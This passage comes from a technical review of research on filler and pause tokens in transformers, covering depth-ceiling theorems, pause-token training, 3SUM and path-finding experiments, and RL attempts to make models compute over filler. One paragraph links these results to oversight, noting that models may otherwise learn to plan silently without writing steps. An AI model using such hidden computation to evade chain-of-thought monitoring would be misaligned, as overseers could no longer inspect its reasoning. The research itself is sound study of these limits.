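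Most of this theory concerns whether a suitable transformer exists. He and colleagues instead ask what a model that someone has already trained can do without the content of its chain of thought. They define the *ceiling* of a task as the best accuracy that any circuit of a given fixed depth and polynomial size can reach on it. Three theorems follow:

- **Necessity.** If someone replaces a model's chain with filler, or with anything else that doesn't depend on what the chain contained, the model's accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling. Choosing the filler and then running the model once is itself a fixed-depth computation.
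- **Depth.** No fixed-depth computation can closely imitate the chain of a model that beats the ceiling. If a model scores 0.9 on a task with a ceiling of 0.3, the imitation must differ from the model's own distribution of chains by at least 0.6, on a scale where 1 means no overlap.
- **Locality.** Once the chain is complete, a fixed-depth computation can read the answer from it and the question, because the model itself needs only one more pass to do so.

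The theorems hold however the model was trained, but they give only a ceiling, so a model that starts below it can still gain from filler. He et al. write that filler recovers the benefit of a chain only on tasks with a ceiling of one, a stronger claim than the Necessity theorem supports.

If TC0 and NC1 differ, the ceiling on accuracy for the cups approaches 1/60, the same as guessing. This holds only for sufficiently long lists of moves, because at any single length a large enough circuit could store every answer in a table. For models with constant precision, He et al. get a similar result from parity without assuming that TC0 and NC1 differ.

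They tested the theorems on small four-layer transformers trained to write the running result after every move. These models solved lists of 8 to 128 moves perfectly. When filler, random tokens or a template replaced this chain of results, accuracy fell to between 0.0148 and 0.0188, compared with 0.0167 for guessing. Models trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer also depended on the chain, scoring 0.71 to 0.80 at 32 moves with it and less than 0.02 without it.

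Those figures match the ceiling, but depth probably doesn't explain all of the drop. Accuracy fell to chance even on lists of eight moves, and also on the dial, which needs hardly any depth. A model that can always read the running result from its context never needs to learn another method, so it has no other method to use when the chain is removed.

In a second experiment, which gives cleaner evidence about depth, He and colleagues trained models without a chain, using a loss that scored the running result at every position of the input. Models with two layers tracked about 8 moves correctly, those with four about 30, and those with eight about 110. Longer inputs did not extend these limits. If each layer combined moves in pairs once, these models would cover 4, 16 and 256 moves. The two smaller models did better than that, so a layer can handle several steps of a problem that looks sequential.

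The same experiments also show that learning can fall far short of what an architecture allows. On one 60-element problem that a TC0 circuit can solve, models without a chain of thought reached an accuracy of only 1/4 at 128 moves. Models that learned to write down only some of the running results stayed at chance, although a four-layer model can combine about 30 moves in one pass. Training was therefore probably the obstacle, at least where the gaps between written results were short.

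He and colleagues then gave the cups problem, reworded as rotations of an object, to open Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The prompt listed the result of every rotation from every starting orientation. With its full chain, Qwen3-32B solved 62% of problems with four rotations and 29% of those with eight. No model scored above 3% at any length with filler or with no chain. The models did equally badly on the dial, whose ceiling is one. Four rotations take only four lookups in a row, and Qwen3-32B has dozens of layers, so these failures are weak evidence about the depth limit.

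Results were less extreme on ordinary mathematics problems. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, replacing the chain with filler lowered the accuracy of four open reasoning models by 52 to 60 percentage points. Qwen3-32B lost 82 points on the 2024 AIME, a harder competition. The models still solved 13% to 33% of MATH-500 without their chains, and the largest model did best. The highest score a model could reach on these benchmarks without a chain is unknown, so the losses include both work that needs more depth and work that the models could do internally but have only learned to do in writing.

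The models also depended on the order of words in the chain. Shuffling its sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, but shuffling its tokens lowered accuracy about as much as removing the chain, even though at least a third of the shuffled chains still contained the answer. He et al. attribute this to the sequential work of putting the tokens back in order. That explanation is doubtful, because fixed-depth circuits can sort, and the models may not have been trained on scrambled text.

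### How width can make room for a second step

Most real questions fall between 3SUM and the cups. They require a few steps in order, and each step involves some work that a model can divide up. Extra width can help with these questions in two ways.

A model can work out several possible answers before it knows which one it needs. A commenter on *Filler tokens don’t allow sequential reasoning* gives the example of a prompt that lists Paris, Washington DC and London, then asks which country the second city is in. The model has probably retrieved all three countries by the time it finishes reading the list, so it only has to select one. The commenter would expect the model to do much worse if it first had to produce a list of capitals without writing it out, even though the number of steps would still be small. Filler tokens could give the model similar space to work on candidates that the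 prompt doesn't name.

Width can also free up layers. The question "When was Obama's wife born?" needs one lookup to find Michelle Obama and another to find her birth year. Another commenter points out that these lookups have to happen in the right order within the stack. If the model identifies Michelle Obama only after the layers that hold birth years, it is too late to look hers up. The commenter who raised the example reported that models were similarly bad at such questions with dots and with no written reasoning, and much better when they could write the intermediate name. The test was informal and has no published figures, so it is weak evidence about current models.

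Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has 12 layers, but the first lookup takes eight and the second takes six, for a total of 14. If the model can spread the first lookup across a row of dots and finish it in five layers, the total drops to 11 and the second lookup becomes possible. This works only if the model can also retrieve birth years in layers 6 to 11. If it can retrieve them only in earlier layers, the name still comes too late, however many dots there are. Writing "Michelle Obama" solves the problem because the second lookup can then start from layer 1.

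## Training models with pause tokens

Extra positions let a model do more computation in parallel, but the model has to learn to use them. Most research on training models to do this builds on the work of Goyal and colleagues, who coined the term "pause token" and ran the first extensive experiments. In earlier attempts, rows of periods did not help models that had never trained with them, and dummy tokens added only during training on the final task brought minimal gains. Goyal and colleagues suspected that the extra tokens had been introduced too late, so they added them during pretraining.

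### The method

During pretraining, copies of a single pause token fill 10% of each 2,048-token sequence, at random places in the text. If two pauses fall between "France" and "is" in "The capital of France is Paris", for example, the model has to predict "is" only at the second pause, two positions later than usual. The model never learns to produce pauses, so whoever runs it has to supply them.

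For fine-tuning, the researchers added 10 or 50 pause tokens to the end of every question and computed the loss only on the answer. At inference, the model normally gets the same number of pauses, and the software ignores its outputs before the last pause.

One model had about a billion parameters and another had 130 million. Each was trained on 200 billion tokens of C4, a collection of web text. Pause tokens counted towards that total, so the models trained with them got 10% less real text.

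### Pauses in pretraining, fine-tuning, both or neither

Goyal and colleagues tested whether a model needs pause tokens in pretraining, fine-tuning or both by comparing all four combinations of the two stages with and without pauses on nine tasks. The scores below are for the larger model, averaged over five fine-tuning runs. Where fine-tuning used pauses, the score is the better of the results with 10 and 50 pause tokens.

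| Task | Neither | Fine-tuning only | Pretraining only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SQuAD (find the answer in a passage) | 36.4 | 40.2 | 38.4 | 55.9 |
| CommonSenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 26.9 | 28.8 | 27.7 | 34.8 |
| Natural Questions (recall facts) | 23.6 | 24.3 | 24.3 | 26.9 |
| WebQuestions (recall facts) | 13.7 | 12.4 | 15.0 | 16.0 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 16.4 | 18.5 | 13.7 | 18.8 |
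| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 29.9 | 30.7 | 31.1 | 31.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 7.5 | 6.9 | 7.7 | 8.5 |
| PhysicalIQA (physical common sense) | 73.3 | 74.0 | 74.1 | 74.2 |
| HellaSwag (choose the next sentence) | 37.8 | 37.9 | 37.9 | 37.8 |

With pauses in both stages, the model improved on eight of the nine tasks, but the gains were large only on SQuAD and CommonSenseQA. The one-point gain on GSM8K is about the size of the variation between runs. Reporting the better of two pause counts also gives the pause models a slight advantage.

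Adding pause tokens only during fine-tuning raised scores slightly on some tasks and lowered them on GSM8K and WebQuestions. Goyal and colleagues conjecture that standard pretraining strongly biases a model toward computing its answer quickly, and that a short fine-tuning run does not undo this bias.

The pretraining-only model trained with pauses but answers without them, so it shows how much of the benefit comes from better training alone. On SQuAD, that was 2 of the nearly 20 points gained, so most of the gain depended on having pauses when the model answered. On CoQA and PhysicalIQA, most of the small gain remained without pauses at answer time.

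The 130-million-parameter model improved on six tasks, but the SQuAD gain disappeared. Goyal and colleagues had thought a small model might benefit more because it starts with less capacity. They suggest it may instead have too few parameters to carry out many different computations at once. Two model sizes are limited evidence, and Jang and colleagues saw the opposite pattern with filler tokens.

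Later work weakens the conclusion that pauses must appear in pretraining. In *Catch Your Breath*, Galashov, Jones and colleagues (2025) got clear gains by fine-tuning Gemma models with pauses after standard pretraining. They credit three design changes. They put pauses after every token instead of at random, gave the first, second and third pause in a run separate identities, and let a run share one position number. But they also fine-tuned on 6.4 million sequences of web text, or about 13 billion tokens, whereas Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned their larger model for at most 20,000 steps on the examples of a single task. Fine-tuning on that much web text is closer to extra pretraining, and it may explain the gains as much as the design does. A model can probably learn to use pauses late if it gets a lot of varied text.

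### The number of pauses, and removing them

The best number of pause tokens depends on the task. On GSM8K, ten pause tokens gave 8.5% accuracy and fifty gave 7.7%, almost the same as none. On SQuAD, fifty scored 4 points higher than ten. Goyal and colleagues suggest that beyond some number, which also differs between tasks, the pauses overwhelm the attention mechanism.

They also varied the number of pauses at test time. A model fine-tuned with ten pauses got gradually worse as the number moved away from ten, but it still beat the standard model with only five. With no pauses at test time, the model trained with pauses in both stages did drastically worse.

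Fine-tuning had always made the model begin its answer at the last pause. Without any pauses, it has to begin at the end of the question, which it has never practised, so the drop doesn't prove that computation at the pauses had improved the answers. The pretraining-only model is a fairer comparison, because its fine-tuning taught it to answer from the end of the question.

Moving the pauses to the front of the question lowered the SQuAD score from 55.9 to 44.0, still above the standard model's 36.4. Attention within the prompt runs in both directions in these fine-tuned models, so even pauses at the front could attend to the question, which would not be possible in an ordinary causal model.

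### Letting the model choose when to answer

With a fixed run of pauses, the model has to wait for the last one even if its prediction was better earlier. Galashov and colleagues train it to choose. They put up to three pauses after every token, and at each step the model can either predict the next word or output "don't know", which moves the decision on to the next pause. If $t_i$ is the probability it gives to the right word at step i, and $d_i$ the probability of "don't know", the loss for one word is

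$$\ell=-\log\sum_{i=1}^{M}\Big[(1-d_i)\prod_{j<i}d_j\Big]\,t_i,\qquad d_M=0$$

The part in brackets is the probability that the model answers at step i, and setting $d_M$ to zero forces an answer at the last step. Suppose there are two pauses, and the right word has probability 0.2 at the token itself, 0.6 at the first pause and 0.5 at the second. A model with $d_1$ = 0.9 and $d_2$ = 0.1 usually answers at the first pause, and its loss is 0.60. If it had to wait for the second pause, its loss would be 0.69.

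This loss scores the prediction at every step, weighted by the probability that the model answers at that step. Goyal and colleagues' method scores only the last pause in each run. In these tests, pauses were more useful when the loss covered all of them.

Galashov and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma3-4B on C4 and measured its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Perplexity was 10.67 without pauses, 10.36 with three fixed pauses, and 10.13 when the model could choose when to stop pausing. Three repeat runs gave almost identical figures. In the same order, scores were 49.2%, 52.7% and 54.0% on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, and 47.6%, 53.2% and 53.9% on GSM8K. Nearly all of the GSM8K gain therefore came from having pauses at all. HellaSwag rose from 24.7% without pauses to 27.9% with learned stopping, but it has four options per question, so the score without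 pauses was no better than chance.

The model tended to use many pauses after plural nouns and few after fragments such as "didn", where the next token is almost certain. Its requests for pauses only roughly predicted when waiting would help, with correlations between 0.16 and 0.38. They also saved no computation in these tests, because the software always inserted all three pauses and the model only chose which output to use.

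### New tokens for a frozen model

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Latent Computation in Transformers with Latent Tokens*, froze Llama-3.2-1B and trained only the vectors of a few new *latent tokens*. The software inserts these tokens into both the question and the answer, for example before every comma. Each group goes before a token that is already known, so the model never has to predict anything from the group, and the loss excludes all of these positions. The latent tokens share the position number of the token that follows them, so the other tokens keep their ordinary numbering.

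One test lists variables such as "Var3=17" and asks for the sum of two of them. The training lists had 5 to 14 variables. On lists of roughly 30 to 50, a model with two latent tokens before every comma was 93.8% accurate. To test whether extra computation alone explained this accuracy, Sun and colleagues also trained versions with 20 latent tokens, all at the start of the question or all at the end. Both scored about 53%.

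Those versions had 20 trained vectors instead of two, so the number of new parameters cannot explain the result. The comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of extra computation, because the token counts did not match at test time. Twenty tokens matched the average number during training, but a test list of 40 variables has about 40 commas and therefore about 80 latent tokens. Sun and colleagues suggest that the tokens act as anchors for finding the right entry. If so, some of the gain comes from marking places in the list, which makes it easier to search.

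### Copies made inside the network

*Thoughtbubbles* (Liu, Murty and colleagues, 2026) adds positions partway through the layers instead of in the text. Before layers 3, 7 and 11, a small learned function gives each position's vector one score for keeping it and another for copying it. The model keeps the highest-scoring vectors, up to twice the number of input tokens, and always keeps each token's original. At the output, it combines each token's copies into one prediction, weighted by their scores.

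The scores also control how strongly other positions attend to a vector and how much each layer can change it. Training on the ordinary next-token loss can therefore raise the score of a copy that helps with a prediction, so nobody has to mark the difficult words or decide where the pauses go. The trained models made more copies where their next-word predictions were less certain.

At 1.9 billion parameters, such a model reached a perplexity of 12.7 after 20 billion training tokens, while a standard model reached 15.0 after 40 billion. It also beat the standard model on every other measure except ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions, where it scored 24.5% against 26.2%, and GSM8K, where both scored 31.5%. Liu and colleagues nevertheless write that it won on every measure. Using half the tokens did not halve the computing, because copying roughly doubles the number of positions from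 the third layer onwards.

Their tests on smaller models, with 150 to 772 million parameters, include a better control that duplicates every input token. This control used slightly more compute than the new method but got worse perplexity, so where positions are added seems to matter as well as how many.

### Computing time, parameters or altered training

Extra parameters explain very little of the improvement, because a pause token adds only one vector, about a millionth of the parameters in the larger model that Goyal and colleagues trained. With a 100-token prompt, adding ten pauses takes about as much computation as adding two layers to the model's 24. They argue that two more layers could not have raised the SQuAD score nearly as much. This is plausible, but they base it on general experience with scaling and did not test it.

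The case for computing time is stronger, mainly because most of the SQuAD gain required pauses when the model answered. Galashov and colleagues also trained a model without pauses on four times as much text, using the same amount of compute. Its perplexity was still higher than that of the model that chose when to answer. But both models had already been through standard pretraining, so they may have had little left to learn from more web text.

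*The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (Monea, Godey and colleagues, 2026) describes the best attempt to separate computing from training. It starts from the idea that predicting the next word and storing information for later words compete for the same internal state. The design inserts an extra token after every word and makes all the predictions at these extra tokens, so the word positions can be used to store information. Later positions can attend to every earlier word, but only to about the 64 most recent extra tokens.

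A control used exactly the same amount of computing but made the extra tokens handle both prediction and long-term storage. In the largest models, with 1.7 billion parameters, the standard transformer had a loss of 2.458, the control 2.410 and the full design 2.390. Extra computing without separating the two jobs therefore gave about 70% of the improvement, compared with half in the smallest models. Part of the benefit of an inserted token thus seems to come from other positions no longer having to make their own predictions.

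The design nearly doubles the computation needed for training, and two later papers try to avoid this. *Almost Free State Prediction Separation* (2026) uses a pause that stores no keys or values, so no other position can read it. This still lowered the loss of a 1-billion-parameter model by 0.02 to 0.03. *Which State Should Prediction Read?* (Kim, 2026) separates the two jobs without extra computation. With equal computation, this separation gave models with up to 327 million parameters a loss 0.042 to 0.079 below that of standard transformers.

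*Towards Understanding Pause Token Fine-Tuning Dynamics* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026) argues that pauses help largely by changing what fine-tuning does to a model. In a small experiment, a two-layer transformer learned one set of number sequences and then a second. Without pauses, learning the second set raised the loss on the first to about 6. With unscored pauses in the second set, the loss rose to only about 1.5, even though the test on the first set contained no pauses. When the experiment was repeated with longer training, the difference was smaller, with a loss of 5.8 without pauses and 2.7 with them. Because only the second set contained pauses, the model could also use them to tell the sets apart, and this alone could have reduced its forgetting of the first.

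They then fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models on mathematics and code, placing pauses at the ends of reasoning steps or lines of code. Average mathematics scores rose by 1.7 to 6.3 points over ordinary fine-tuning. Placement made a large difference in Qwen3-1.7B:

| Fine-tuning of Qwen3-1.7B | Mathematics | Code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No pauses | 51.4 | 65.2 |
| Pauses between question and response | 50.5 | 66.6 |
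| Pauses at random places | 49.7 | 65.3 |
| Pauses before words the model finds hard | 46.4 | 66.9 |
| Pauses at the ends of steps, not scored | 53.9 | 67.7 |
| Pauses at the ends of steps, scored | 51.3 | 64.9 |

All the pause versions used the same number of pauses, so computing time cannot explain the differences between them. The last two rows suggest that leaving the pauses out of the loss also helps. The evidence for mathematics is weak because 2.0 of the 2.6 points between those rows come from four extra correct answers on AMC23, which has only 40 problems. On code, the unscored version did better on all four benchmarks.

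The mask had less effect in another of their experiments. They trained a simple classifier to read the result of a reasoning step from the model's internal state at the period that ends the step. The classifier was right 13% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, 28% with unscored pauses and 27% with scored ones. With a pause after the period, the model no longer has to predict the first word of the next step at the period, whether or not the loss scores the pause.

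The clearest sign that pauses can help through training alone comes from reinforcement learning. Kim and colleagues let the model make its attempts without pauses and inserted them only when calculating the update. Average accuracy rose by 1.3 points in one model and 0.4 in another. These gains are small, and much smaller than the SQuAD result, so altering training probably has a real effect but does not fully replace the extra computing time.

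### Why these results do not measure serial depth

London and Kanade proved that pauses add power at a fixed depth, and Goyal and colleagues similarly explain their own results as the effect of extra width. In their example, a model answers a question by comparing each answer option with each piece of evidence. Four options and five pieces of evidence require 20 comparisons, which the model can make all at once. The largest gain, on SQuAD, is consistent with this explanation because a model can divide up the work of searching a passage.

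None of these benchmarks could have revealed a gain in depth. Perplexity averages over every word in a text, and most words can be predicted without a chain of steps. GSM8K problems do require sequential steps, but both Galashov et al. and Liu et al. let their models write the steps out, which adds depth with or without pauses. A test of depth would have to stop the model from writing out its steps and lengthen the chain while holding everything else constant, as in the shuffled cups problem.

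## Training models to compute over filler tokens

Artificial problems make it easier to tell what a model gains from extra positions, because a researcher knows how much work each problem takes and can make the problem harder until the model fails without them. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman used two such problems to give the first clear example of a transformer that succeeds only when given a row of dots. The result depended heavily on the training data, and later experiments have also found that models rarely learn to use filler from correct answers alone.

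### Dots in place of written steps

The main task is a version of 3SUM. The model receives a list of short tuples of digits and must predict whether any three of them sum to zero modulo 10 in every coordinate. The tuples (7, 5), (2, 2) and (1, 3) qualify, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both equal 10. A list of 6 tuples contains 20 triples, and a list of 12 contains 220. Longer tuples require more additions per triple.

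Pfau and colleagues trained a Llama-style transformer with four layers and 34 million parameters from scratch on ten million lists. Half of the training sequences had written steps between the list and the answer, and the other half had dots there. For comparison, they trained models to answer straight after the list, using five times as many training steps.

With three digits per tuple, the models solved lists of 6 with or without dots. On lists of 12, accuracy was 100% with dots and 66% without, which Pfau and colleagues describe as near random. A gap also appeared on shorter lists if the tuples were long enough, which took three digits per tuple for lists of 10 and six for lists of 8.

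The training loss excluded the list but scored the dots like any other token. A model can therefore learn to use scored positions for hidden computation, at least when their tokens are as easy to predict as dots.

To test whether the model used the dots for computation, Pfau and colleagues took a model trained on lists of 14 items with 184 dots, about two for each of the 91 pairs. They froze everything except the last attention layer, then retrained that layer to answer from fewer dots. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of them. This fits the parallel search over pairs, which needs only one dot per pair.

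The retrained layer might have done some of this work. The control was the same test on lists of ten single digits, a problem a model can solve without any dots. The retrained layer scored 100% on it with 2% of the dots, the smallest share tested. More dots raised accuracy only on the harder problem, which is good evidence that the frozen layers had stored useful results at the dots.

The task was easier than it would be in ordinary text. Each tuple was given to the model as a vector that encoded its digits and its position in the list, so the model did not have to assemble the numbers from separate tokens.

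### A question that arrives at the end

The other task, 2SUM-Transform, is to count the pairs in a list that sum to zero. A transformer can normally do this in one pass, so Pfau and colleagues scrambled the list by shifting every digit. They used one of ten sets of shifts, and only the last token of the question identifies which. Because attention is causal, a model without filler must decode the whole list and count the pairs at that last token. A model has the same problem when a question follows a long document.

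Here the filler repeated the scrambled list with a dot after each entry, which gave the model a position for decoding each one. The version with written steps replaced each dot with the decoded entry. The best of five runs scored 93.6% with filler, 95.1% with written steps and 78.7% with neither. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 63%. Results varied a lot between runs, so the best run overstates typical performance. The repeated list is not strictly filler, since it differs between problems, but it adds no new information.

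### Why the written steps had to be parallel

When Pfau and colleagues trained models only on dots and answers, accuracy on lists of 14 stayed at about 71% in all three runs, no better than without dots. The same network could solve these lists when half of its training sequences contained written steps, so it had enough capacity, but training on correct answers alone did not teach it the method.

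The written steps that worked list the sum of every pair in a fixed order. Each sum depends only on the original list, and each position in the sequence always corresponds to the same pair. A model that has learned to compute the seventh sum can therefore still compute it when the tokens before it are dots. In effect, the model learns what to compute at each position from the written examples and learns to do it without the text from the dotted ones.

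Pfau and colleagues also tried steps closer to how a person might work. These steps list a triple only if its first digits sum to zero, then check the remaining digits. The content at each position therefore depends on the results of earlier steps, and replacing the steps with dots removes those results. Eight of nine models trained on a mixture of these steps and dots did no better on dots than models without filler, even with twice as much training. The ninth, on lists of 10, scored over 95%, but it still scored 93% with a tenth of its dots, so it probably made little use of them.

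Most human explanations resemble this adaptive kind, because each step builds on the last. Pfau and colleagues therefore expected language models to learn to use filler only if natural text contained enough parallel problems and parallel worked examples. Some recent models benefit from filler without special training, so either pretraining supplies such examples or large models can learn from weaker examples.

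### Looking for the steps under the dots

In *Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Bharadwaj (2024) trained a model with the same architecture and applied the logit lens to each of its four layers. In the first two layers, the most likely tokens were mainly numbers from the written solution. Dots began to appear in layer 3 and dominated layer 4, where the token from the written solution often ranked second. Bharadwaj concludes that the model works out the steps in its lower layers and then overwrites them with dots.

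Bharadwaj then changed the software so that whenever the model's first choice was a dot, it wrote the model's second choice instead. This produced readable steps without lowering accuracy. Replacing the dots with random tokens did much worse.

These steps may not have been the hidden computation, because the model may have solved the lists without using the dots. The lists had seven tuples of three digits, and the results of Pfau and colleagues suggest that a model of this size needs no dots to solve them. The training data also mixed dots with adaptive steps, the combination that had failed to teach other models to use dots.

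The altered decoding may not show what the model computed over the dots. Once the software replaces the first dot with a number, the text matches the start of a written solution, which half of the training sequences contained. The model could then produce an ordinary chain of thought that it would never have computed over dots. The layer-by-layer readings avoid this problem, but a token that is readable in a lower layer may still play no part in the answer. To show that it does, a researcher would have to change the state at a dot and see whether the answer changes.

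### How much a model can discover from the answer alone

Training on dots and answers failed, which raises the question of how complicated a method a model can find when training scores only the final answer. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) studied this in *The Depth Ceiling*, using a path-finding task with an adjustable number of steps.

The task uses a star-shaped graph, with a source node in the middle and several branches of equal length. The input is a shuffled list of connections between numbered nodes, followed by the source and a target at the end of one branch. The model has to output the first node on the path from the source to the target. Suppose the source is 5, the target is 17, and the relevant connections are 8–17, 42–8 and 5–42. The model can trace the path back from 17 to 8 to 42, which is the answer because it is next to the source. All the branches look alike near the source,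 so a model that doesn't trace a path can only guess, and with four branches it would be right a quarter of the time.

The loss covered only the answer. Each model trained on branches of a single length, so it could not learn the method on short branches and then extend it to longer ones. Xu and colleagues began with branches of three nodes, because with two nodes the answer is the target's neighbor.

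| Model | Training examples per graph type | Longest branch above chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small transformer trained from scratch | 100,000 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10,000 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2,000 | 4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10,000 | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2,000 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | None, three examples in the prompt | 7 |

The small transformer had 1.6 million parameters, so a very large increase in scale added only two steps. Larger models handled many branches more easily, and all the fine-tuned language models solved graphs with ten branches of three nodes, which the small transformer could not. GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026 and was not available for fine-tuning. Its figure is also less impressive than it looks, because a model counts as succeeding at a length if it does detectably better than chance for at least one number of branches.

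Whether a model learns the method at all seems to depend partly on luck. The failures do not seem to come from a shortage of layers, since the small transformer had eight layers and versions with 16 or 32 still failed on branches of four nodes. With five-node branches, Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on graphs with four or five branches but did no better than guessing on graphs with two, three or ten, while GPT-4o failed only on graphs with four. A fixed limit on sequential steps would not produce such an irregular pattern.

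Models first learned to output any neighbor of the source, which brings accuracy up to chance. After that, accuracy either jumped to nearly 100% or never improved, and in the small transformer's failed runs the model memorized its training graphs instead. This is probably because tracing half of a path gives no better answer than guessing, so a partly working method does not lower the loss. The model would have to find nearly the whole method before training could reinforce any part of it.

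Models could use the method on longer branches than they could learn it from. Those trained on branches of five nodes performed above chance on branches of up to eight, but those trained directly on six, seven or eight never did better than guessing. Accuracy still fell as the branches grew, and many of the wrong answers were nodes further along the correct branch. In Qwen2.5-7B these made up 95% of the errors, as if the model had started at the target and stopped too early.

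Writing out the steps removed most of the difficulty. When the training answers included the path back from the target, all the fine-tuned open language models learned to solve branches of 20 nodes after only about 20 updates. Xu and colleagues then deleted those steps from the small transformer's training data one at a time. This taught it to solve branches of six nodes without writing any steps, but only on graphs with two branches.

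Xu and colleagues see the results as encouraging for oversight, since models may have to write out complex plans unless someone teaches them to plan silently. But the experiment deliberately excluded the mix of short and long problems found in ordinary training data, which can help models learn to plan ahead. They cite work by Saparov and colleagues in which small transformers trained on such a mix learned to look at least 15 steps ahead in a single pass. GPT-5.4 had presumably seen plenty of mixed problems in pretraining and still reached only seven steps, which gives their view some support. However, this is one model on one artificial task, and newer models may do better.

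Xu and colleagues' fine-tuning prompt ended with the same instruction of about 25 words after every graph. The loss did not score those words, so they amounted to unsupervised filler, although the study was not designed to test filler. Even with these positions available, the models did not learn longer paths. Because the instruction's length never varied, the experiment cannot show whether the models used these positions at all.

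### Moving written steps into padding

Training can avoid the discovery problem by starting with written steps and gradually removing them. In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove that this works for a version of the parity problem. The input is a string of n values, each +1 or −1. The label is the product of k of them, but the input doesn't indicate which k. Finding all but one of the relevant values reveals nothing about the label, so a partly correct method is as useless here as it was on the graphs. The paper builds on a theorem that, without intermediate steps to learn from, gradient-based training with noisy gradients cannot do meaningfully better than guessing on any practical (polynomial) amount of data.

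The written steps break the product into a tree. With k = 16, they consist of eight products of two values, then four products of those results, then two, then the answer. Training takes four stages:

1. All 15 results appear in the text, and the loss scores every one of them.
2. Zeros replace the first eight results, and the loss scores the remaining seven.
3. Zeros replace the next four, which leaves three in the loss.
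4. Only the answer remains in the loss, after 14 positions of padding.

In stage 1, the first layer learns to give half of its attention to each of the two values it must multiply. Their average is 1 or −1 if the values are equal and 0 if they differ. A fixed function then turns this average into the product:

$$\phi(\pm 1)=1,\qquad \phi(0)=-1$$

In stage 2, zeros replace the first eight results, but those positions still compute the products internally, and the second layer learns to combine them. By the end of training, four layers compute the whole tree in one pass. In general, the method needs $\log_2 k$ layers and as many stages. Each stage takes a single gradient step on a batch somewhat larger than n², and the final error is exponentially small.

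In the final model, each padding position therefore performs its computation even though the loss does not score it, but it learned that computation while the loss did. The theorem covers training that scores these positions first and stops scoring them later, and it gives no reason to think that a position would learn the computation if it were never scored. Similarly, London and Kanade's pause models learned parity only when the loss scored a hint at every pause.

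The proof relies on a heavily simplified transformer. Training changes only the attention weights, and attention depends on position alone. The function $\phi$ replaces the feedforward network. Fixed gates specify which positions each layer writes to, and a mask lets each level of the tree read only the levels below it. Training rounds the weights to whole numbers after every step so that later stages don't disturb earlier ones. The design therefore supplies the shape of the tree, and the model only has to learn which two positions feed into each result.

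Huang and colleagues also trained a four-layer network of this kind on strings of 30 values, 16 of which counted toward the answer. The loss jumped at the start of each new stage but quickly fell again, and the network reached a final accuracy of 100%. They acknowledge that applying the method to language models would be harder, because most reasoning has no ready-made tree showing which steps to remove first.

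*Unlocking the Working Memory of Large Language Models for Latent Reasoning* describes a similar approach for pretrained models and school mathematics. Aichberger and Hochreiter add short blocks of special tokens after the question, one block for each step of a written solution. After each block, the model must produce the next step. In early trials, they gradually replaced the written steps with blocks, but the model could predict each step from the text before it and ignore the blocks. They solved this with a mask that hides the other written steps, so the information has to pass through the blocks.

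A second stage drops the written steps and trains the model to predict the final answer after every block. With GPT-2 and Llama-3.2 models, this matched or beat other methods for training models to reason without text. The loss never scores the block tokens, but it scores the text predicted immediately after each block, so every block gets a training signal. This gives the model much more guidance than scoring a single answer at the end of a long row of dots, but it requires a written solution for every training problem.

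### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on a large model

Baherwani and colleagues tried to train Qwen3-235B, a large open model that had benefited from filler only in some settings, to make better use of filler. They first fine-tuned the model to imitate outputs in which Claude Opus 4.5, which does benefit, had written filler before its answers. They varied the type of filler, whether they used all the arithmetic problems or only those Claude had solved, and whether the loss covered the whole output or only the answer.

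Every version improved at the task, but none did better with filler than without it. Baherwani and colleagues think this is unsurprising, because the useful computation happens inside Claude and leaves no trace in the filler, so copying a row of dots only teaches a model to write dots. Changing the loss mask made no difference, but this is weak evidence about masks in general because nothing in the data demonstrated how to use filler.

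They then used reinforcement learning on arithmetic and on multiplication of four-digit numbers. The prompt contained ten solved examples with filler and told the model that it could choose its own filler from a list of types. For each problem the model made 32 attempts, and an attempt earned a reward of 1 if the answer was exactly right and 0 otherwise. Training then weighted each attempt by

$$A=\frac{R-\bar R}{\bar R}$$

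where R is its reward and $\bar R$ is the average over all 32 attempts. A correct answer gets a weight of 1 if half of the attempts succeed and 15 if only two do, so rare successes count for much more.

The weights applied only to the answer tokens, so training did not score the filler tokens directly, though gradients from the answer could still reach them. If the absence of direct training pressure were enough for a model to learn to use these positions for useful computation, the model should have had a reasonable chance of doing so in this setup.

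On multiplication, the model's choice of filler changed quickly, settling within about 30 training steps on NATO code words (alpha, bravo, charlie), colors and fruits. On arithmetic, its preferences were still shifting late in training, and it invented new kinds of filler, such as lists of cities and shapes. The benefit was small. On multiplication, filler raised the chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts by about one percentage point over answering without filler.

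These preferences may not reflect which filler types helped. Training gave no direct credit for the choice of filler, so the choice could have drifted as a side effect of changes to the weights that produce both the filler and the answer. The accuracy figures support this. Before training, NATO words raised multiplication accuracy by 2.9 points, but after 114 steps in which the model could choose its filler freely, they lowered it by 1.7 points. Counting and dots had become the most helpful types, with gains of 2.0 and 1.7 points.

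In a larger test on 10,000 multiplication problems, the trained model scored 73.19% without filler, 73.62% when the researchers supplied random numbers, and 73.30% when it wrote random numbers itself. Neither score with filler differs significantly from the score without it. Reinforcement learning raised the model's multiplication accuracy without examples in the prompt from 42.0% to 66.5%. However, the original model scored about 70% when the prompt included ten examples, so much of that improvement may have come from learning what the examples would have taught it.

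This negative result covers one model, two kinds of problem and a fairly short training run. Reinforcement learning mostly strengthens what a model already does some of the time, and Qwen3-235B had only a slight and unreliable ability to build on. Its training also lacked the written steps that had worked in the small models, which showed what to compute at each position. Claude Opus 4.5 benefits from filler on the same multiplication problems, so the task is probably not the obstacle.

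## Experiments that change which positions the loss covers

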